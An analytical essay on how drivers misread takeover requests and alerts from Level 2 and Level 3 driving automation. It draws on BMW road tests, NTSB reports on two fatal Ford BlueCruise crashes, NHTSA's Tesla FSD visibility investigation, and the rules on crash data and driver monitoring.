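*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) provides some support for this. It reports on a hidden-driver study of 16 people, apparently based on the same drives near Gothenburg in which these researchers counted mode errors. Drivers made errors whichever display they had, and the researchers concluded that preconceptions about the system were a major cause. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a better display. Interviews are a good way to learn what a driver had assumed, but people explaining an error afterwards may make their thinking sound tidier than it was.

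### What a manual teaches

The owner's manual could give drivers more accurate expectations, but research cited by Kim and colleagues found that few owners read it and that those who did often had trouble applying what they had read. Novakazi attributes the neglect of manuals partly to their technical and abstract content. Most buyers also receive little or no information about driving automation when they collect a new car.

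In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) used BMW's manual for the 7 Series to prepare a road test for TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They copied out 34 conditions for the Personal Pilot, BMW's Level 3 system at the time. A driver who read the manual carefully would find them in one long list. Grouping them makes it easier to see which failures a driver could spot.

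| Type of condition | Number | Examples | Could a driver see the problem on looking up? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Road and traffic | 12 | A traffic queue, a vehicle ahead, visible lane boundaries | Often, but not the end of an approved stretch |
| Weather | 2 | A dry road, temperatures that are not too low | Rain yes, temperature only on a display |
| Location, data and settings | 7 | Current maps, mobile reception, an active service contract | No |
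| The car and its sensors | 8 | Clean sensors, enough washer fluid, recommended tyres | Rarely |
| The driver | 5 | An upright position, a fastened seat belt, no gloves | Not by looking at the road |

The list is informative, but it gives the conditions for using the system and doesn't explain its takeover requests. Some conditions, such as a service contract, may matter only when the driver switches the system on, while others, such as mobile reception, can change during a journey. The wording is also vague. For example, the list requires bends to have a "sufficiently large" radius but gives no figure that a driver could compare with a road sign.

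According to the manual, the request to take back control can come as an advance warning, a warning or an acute warning, depending on the situation. Van der Ploeg and colleagues write that the manual doesn't make clear how long drivers will have to respond. The testers thought it might be five to ten seconds or less. A driver who relied on the manual wouldn't know about the ten-second minimum in the United Nations rules.

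A few typical scenes helped drivers in the simulator experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A shorter manual with three or four pictures, including one of a failed sensor on an ordinary road, might prepare owners better than a list of 34 conditions.

### A BMW that ignored the accelerator

The TNO team then tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf, using a method from SOTIF, a standard for finding dangers in systems that work as designed. They first diagrammed each exchange between driver and car and noted where a message might go unnoticed, fail to register or mislead. They then tried out the exchanges on the road. They relied on their own observations and gave drivers no questionnaire.

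The team was surprised to learn from the manual that the driver had to let go of the wheel before the car would switch from hands-on to hands-free Level 2 driving. They had understood that the car would switch by itself when conditions allowed. The display message mentioned a comfortable hand position near the wheel, without directly telling the driver to let go.

A more serious surprise came a few seconds after a driver switched on the Personal Pilot in slow traffic. The vehicles ahead sped up, so the conditions for the system no longer held, and the car immediately prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor while his hands only brushed the wheel, and the car did not respond. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said. The car responded to the pedal once he gripped the wheel properly.

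The car followed the United Nations rules, under which pressing the accelerator can switch off such a system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues reasonably classify the event as a misinterpreted warning, but the driver seems to have understood the cause correctly. Traffic was pulling away, and he tried to follow it. He didn't know how to make the car accept his response. A message such as "hold the wheel" would have helped him, whereas "traffic moving" would not have.

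His reaction also shows how poorly a survey can predict behaviour. Kim and colleagues asked people how they would take back control after a request, and let them choose several actions. Of the respondents, 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55% chose braking and only 4% chose the accelerator. They had no traffic accelerating in front of them when they answered. Other drivers in the BMW, who had no urgent need for a pedal, responded to requests without difficulty.

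In another incident, the car was approaching roadworks at about 25 km/h. The head-up display showed a message that the Personal Pilot would end soon, without a countdown or a reason. The driver took this for an early reminder. He was watching the road, so he responded promptly when the takeover request came. A driver reading a phone could have missed the message or assumed there was plenty of time.

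The small team that made these observations had studied the manual closely but still had gaps in its understanding, including one caused by the manual. The observations can't show how often owners would make the same mistakes.

### Asking at the right moment

In a separate project, TNO has also developed a questionnaire. For the first version, 99 people rated six displays online, and TNO (2023) cut the 15 questions to the nine that best distinguished clear displays from unclear ones. Another 23 people then watched film clips of cars switching to or from automated driving. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, used a driving simulator to test whether the questionnaire could distinguish between poor, middling and good designs.

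Such ratings could help a regulator reject a bad display, but they measure whether people find the information clear, not whether they understand it correctly. To test understanding, a researcher has to know the true answer and compare people's answers with it.

For *Who is driving* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, drew likely sources of mode confusion from manuals and owners' forums and recreated them in virtual reality. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants which mode they thought the car was in. Pausing interrupts the drive, but it captures the participant's belief before the car's next movement can correct it.

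Researchers can instead infer drivers' beliefs from their actions. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, note that researchers often judge drivers' understanding of automation this way, and call for more discussion of how good such tests are. Actions can be hard to interpret. A researcher with only the BMW driver's pedal data, for example, might conclude that he had no idea why the car was handing back control.

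## Crash investigations and the rules on alerts

Crash investigators often have little more than pedal and steering data to work out what a driver was thinking. Two of the best-documented recent crashes involved Ford's Level 2 BlueCruise system in early 2024. There is no record that either car asked its driver to take over, so neither crash shows a driver misreading why a car handed back control.

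The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and recommends changes, but other agencies make the rules. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes from the cars' electronic data, physical evidence and police interviews.

### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes, and five seconds of looking away from the road set off an alert. The alert was normally a message on the instrument panel with a chime, but if the driver was looking at the panel, the chime came three seconds later. A driver who still didn't look back at the road would get a continuous sound, then an alert they could feel, and finally braking.

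| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane |
| Deaths | One | Two |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
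| Driver's gaze in the last five seconds, according to the car | Mostly on the centre screen | On the windscreen throughout |
| Takeover request | None recorded, but the main module saved no data | None in the last two seconds |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

These alerts were prompts to look at the road. A Level 2 driver is always responsible for watching the road, so the alerts did not transfer that responsibility.

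The evidence that the car issued no takeover request is stronger for the Philadelphia crash than for the San Antonio one. In Philadelphia, the main BlueCruise module saved its warning status, which covers instructions to resume control, and recorded no warnings in the two seconds before impact. In San Antonio, the module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing.

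The San Antonio driver told police at the scene that he had been following directions to a charging station. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he said of the Honda. About two weeks later, he told Ford that he didn't recall any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road. The car had issued two alerts in the last half-minute before the crash. He may have forgotten them or never taken them in, or he may have been defending himself. Through his lawyer, he declined to speak to the NTSB.

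The Philadelphia driver told police the car was in "auto drive" and estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. She said she didn't know what had happened. The NTSB could not interview her or the other driver, so nobody appears to have asked them what they thought an alert meant.

### A correctly understood alert can still mislead

The second San Antonio alert came when the Ford was about 267 metres from the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the driver had a clear view of the Honda for the last 396 metres (1,300 feet), or about 12 seconds. If he had looked up at the chime and kept looking, he would probably have had time to react.

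The car sounded the alert because of where he was looking, and nothing in the available data indicates that it had detected the Honda. A driver who took the chime for a routine reminder to look up would have been right about its cause but still in danger. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive.

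Not expecting a hazard may have made those glances even less useful. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one. A driver on a quiet motorway at night likewise has little reason to expect a stopped car.

Ford's forward collision warning also combines a display on the instrument panel with chimes. The NTSB doesn't compare the sounds, but a driver who has heard many reminders might mistake a collision warning for another reminder. We can't tell from the Philadelphia crash whether this happens, because the car requested a collision warning less than a quarter of a second before impact, too late to help, and the module didn't record whether the warning reached the driver.

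The closest thing to a handover in either crash came earlier in the San Antonio journey, when BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free mode to a mode in which the driver must hold the wheel. Each time, the instrument panel displayed an instruction to put his hands on the wheel, and the car detected them within two seconds. Both alerts came at least five and a half minutes before the crash.

The NTSB doesn't report why the mode changed. The car switches modes by itself if the driver accelerates past 80 mph, for example, and hands-free driving works only on roads that Ford has approved. Holding the wheel was the right response to either cause, so the driver's actions wouldn't have shown whether he had misidentified it.

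### Why the board blamed overreliance

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was distraction, likely from the navigation display, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it named two probable causes. The driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and was also distracted, likely by a phone, because of overreliance on the automation. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, while Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08.

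Her speed also reduced the time she had to react. The NTSB calculated that the stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 mph, or nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. Another car swerved around them shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time.

Without a photograph, the driver's gaze data would have been misleading. The car classed her as attentive with high confidence, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical model. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen.

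Neither driver described relying on the car, so the evidence for overreliance comes from what they did. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB cited the short glances, the earlier alerts and signs that the driver understood BlueCruise. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB cited the earlier alert and the way the driver seemed to hold her phone to avoid another alert. The agency could not establish how familiar she was with the system.

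Even after driving a car for 11,000 miles, someone may not learn the limit that mattered here, which is that Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford did this because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and cause needless braking. Hands-free driving still works up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. Above that speed, the car depends on automatic emergency braking, which Ford does not expect to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at high speed in the dark.

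A driver whose car has slowed for stationary vehicles at 50 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 75, though nobody knows whether either of these drivers expected this. The term "overreliance" covers both drivers who wrongly believe the car will brake and drivers who know it may not but look away anyway. Better information about the car's limits might help the first group, while stricter monitoring is more likely to help the second.

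The distinction matters because some test-track drivers near Gothenburg hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, and many of them had expected the car to act. That expectation is unlikely to explain the San Antonio crash, because the driver hardly looked at the road. The gaze data alone can't rule it out for the Philadelphia crash, though alcohol and a phone are simpler explanations.

According to the NTSB, inattention or distraction due to overreliance was among the probable causes in all its earlier Level 2 investigations. In some, it inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. It had more direct evidence after the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, because the driver had been playing a game on his phone while the automation was on. When investigators know only that a driver failed to respond, they can't easily tell whether the driver wasn't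 looking or was waiting for the car to act.

### When Tesla's cameras can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is another Level 2 system, and it relies entirely on cameras. Glare, fog and dust can obscure the cameras' view of the road. The car is supposed to detect this and warn the driver.

The US regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation into crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In each of these crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

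Tesla started work on an updated detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

A driver who receives no alert may assume that the cameras can still see. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, says that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter bases this on the reported circumstances of the crashes and doesn't quote any of the drivers.

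The letter has a different emphasis from the regulator's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* describes the problem as crashes "due to lack of driver engagement". An investigator who starts from that description will look for signs that drivers were not paying attention. An investigator would also want to see the alerts to work out what drivers could have known.

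NHTSA asked Tesla for a picture or sound file of every alert, the conditions that trigger it, and whether drivers can dismiss it. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easier to miss, particularly for a driver who isn't looking at the screen. The change may be justified if false alarms had taught drivers to ignore the chime and red alert, but that is speculation. The alert's name also describes the state of the system rather than the glare or fog that degraded it.

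The regulator asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once the obstruction comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long passes between the alert and the automation switching off. In an invented example, a car travelling at 110 km/h meets glare six seconds before it will reach a slow lorry. If the system takes three seconds to recognise the glare and sounds an alert at once, the driver has three seconds left. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds then has 0.3 seconds, or about nine metres, in which to avoid the lorry.

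Advertising may also affect which causes drivers consider. In its letter, the regulator lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. They include a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was answering someone who had written that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him might be slow to connect an alert with fog. The regulator also asks for any research Tesla has done on how well customers understand these limits, which could be valuable if the company has it and the regulator publishes it.

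A separate investigation concerns FSD's behaviour at traffic lights. NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop properly at a red light or misread it. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

### Stopped in a live lane

Two crashes in October 2025 raise the question of why a car stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes one of them. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a lorry hit the back of a Model 3 that had stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. The Tesla's driver died, and the highway patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped.

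Electrek, a news site, matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA by its time, place and vehicle. The report lists a driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Electrek found a similar report for a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup hit it on 31 October. That driver also died.

Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating area, saying these were confidential business information. The public can't tell whether either car was using Autopilot or FSD, or why it stopped. According to Electrek, Tesla withholds the same fields in 99.9% of its crash reports. NHTSA may know more, since the redactions apply to the public file.

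Teslas have a history of braking for obstacles that aren't there, and Electrek suggests the car may have done so in this case. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* points out that the drivers may instead have fallen ill or asleep, and the system may then have stopped the cars. In that case, the cars could have stopped after a series of unanswered alerts.

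Another possible explanation, closer to misattribution, is that the driver was awake, thought the car was waiting for traffic ahead, and left it to move off by itself. Nothing published supports this over the other explanations. A log of alerts and pedal movements could narrow them down, but it could not show what a driver who died had believed.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on 18 November that an investigation had identified three more deaths in crashes where Tesla's filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged. They also questioned how much the public can learn from filings that are so heavily redacted.

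### Why crash statistics miss misattribution

To show that a driver misread the cause of a handover, an investigator needs to know both the real cause and what the driver thought it was, but few crash files contain either.

| What an investigator needs | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Florida Tesla, public file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the car asked the driver to take over | Main module saved nothing | Warning status for the last two seconds | Nothing |
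| Which other alerts came | Two alerts to look at the road | One alert to look at the road, and a collision warning that may not have reached the driver | Nothing |
| Where the driver was looking | Known for the last five seconds | Phone probably mistaken for the road | Nothing |
| What the driver thought was happening | Brief remarks to police and Ford | Brief remarks to police | Nothing, and the driver died |

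Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports on a recent crash in Texas in which the driver overrode Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car then hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. The driver said he had switched FSD on while changing the music and then "passed out". The vehicle data confirm the pedal press but don't show why he pressed it.

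Investigators may also have no data to check a driver's explanation against. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active.

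Some crashes never reach the statistics. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars usually transmit the information themselves. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. NHTSA says Tesla may also have under-reported crashes involving FSD because of limits in its data labelling.

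NHTSA's visibility investigation counts a crash only if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it. Drivers may need longer than that to regain stable control. If a driver took over, misread the situation and crashed 20 seconds later, the crash would fall outside that investigation, though within the 30-second reporting rule.

Each of these gaps further reduces the number of cases that investigators can identify. Suppose that 100 drivers crash after misreading a takeover request, the car saves the request and its cause in 60 of these crashes, 70% of those drivers survive and agree to talk, and investigators ask one in five of them what they thought the request meant. Investigators will then identify only about eight of the 100 cases (60 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 8.4), even if every driver remembers accurately and answers honestly. A small number of reported cases would therefore not mean that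 few occur, though these invented figures are no evidence that misattribution is common.

The NTSB has recommended that all new cars with Level 2 systems record driver alerts, system faults and failed attempts to switch the automation on. NHTSA has increased the period before a crash that US cars must record from 5 to 20 seconds. The requirement doesn't cover automation data, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding it. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash.

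Better recorders would show which alert the driver received and, in some cases, why the car issued it. Investigators would still have to ask drivers what they thought the car was warning them about, preferably before telling them what the data show. Police could ask this at the scene, since it takes almost no effort.

### What the rules require a car to tell the driver

UN Regulation 157 specifies the form and timing of a takeover request in a Level 3 car. It requires the car to record the reason for the request, but not to tell the driver. After a crash, investigators should therefore be able to establish whether the car issued a request and roughly what triggered it, which they could not do in San Antonio.

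Rules for cars that the driver must supervise focus on the driver's attention. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. According to the NTSB, the crashed Fords did not meet the conditions for top scores from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings.

| | Fords in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
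| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | After 10 seconds in total within a 30-second period |
| Look at the road needed to reset the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The three-second rule would have brought the San Antonio driver's last alert forward by two to five seconds, depending on whether he had been looking at the instrument panel. The alert would have come 10 to 13 seconds before impact, about when the Honda came into view. The rule on repeated looks is harder to apply. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. But the timer would have restarted if he had looked at the road for two seconds in between, and the data don't show whether he did.

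An earlier alert would have given him more time to look up but no more information, because the car had apparently not detected anything to warn him about. A new US standard for automatic emergency braking addresses the detection problem. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if the car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, the impact speed would have fallen from 74 mph to about 39 mph.

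The United States has no performance standard for driver-monitoring systems, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to set one. The NTSB also wants national guidelines on how manufacturers should design Level 2 systems to keep drivers engaged. Its recommendations cover when and how a car should alert an inattentive driver, but they don't call for alerts that explain their cause.

The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outside researchers therefore can't check what evidence the authority had that drivers would understand the system's alerts.
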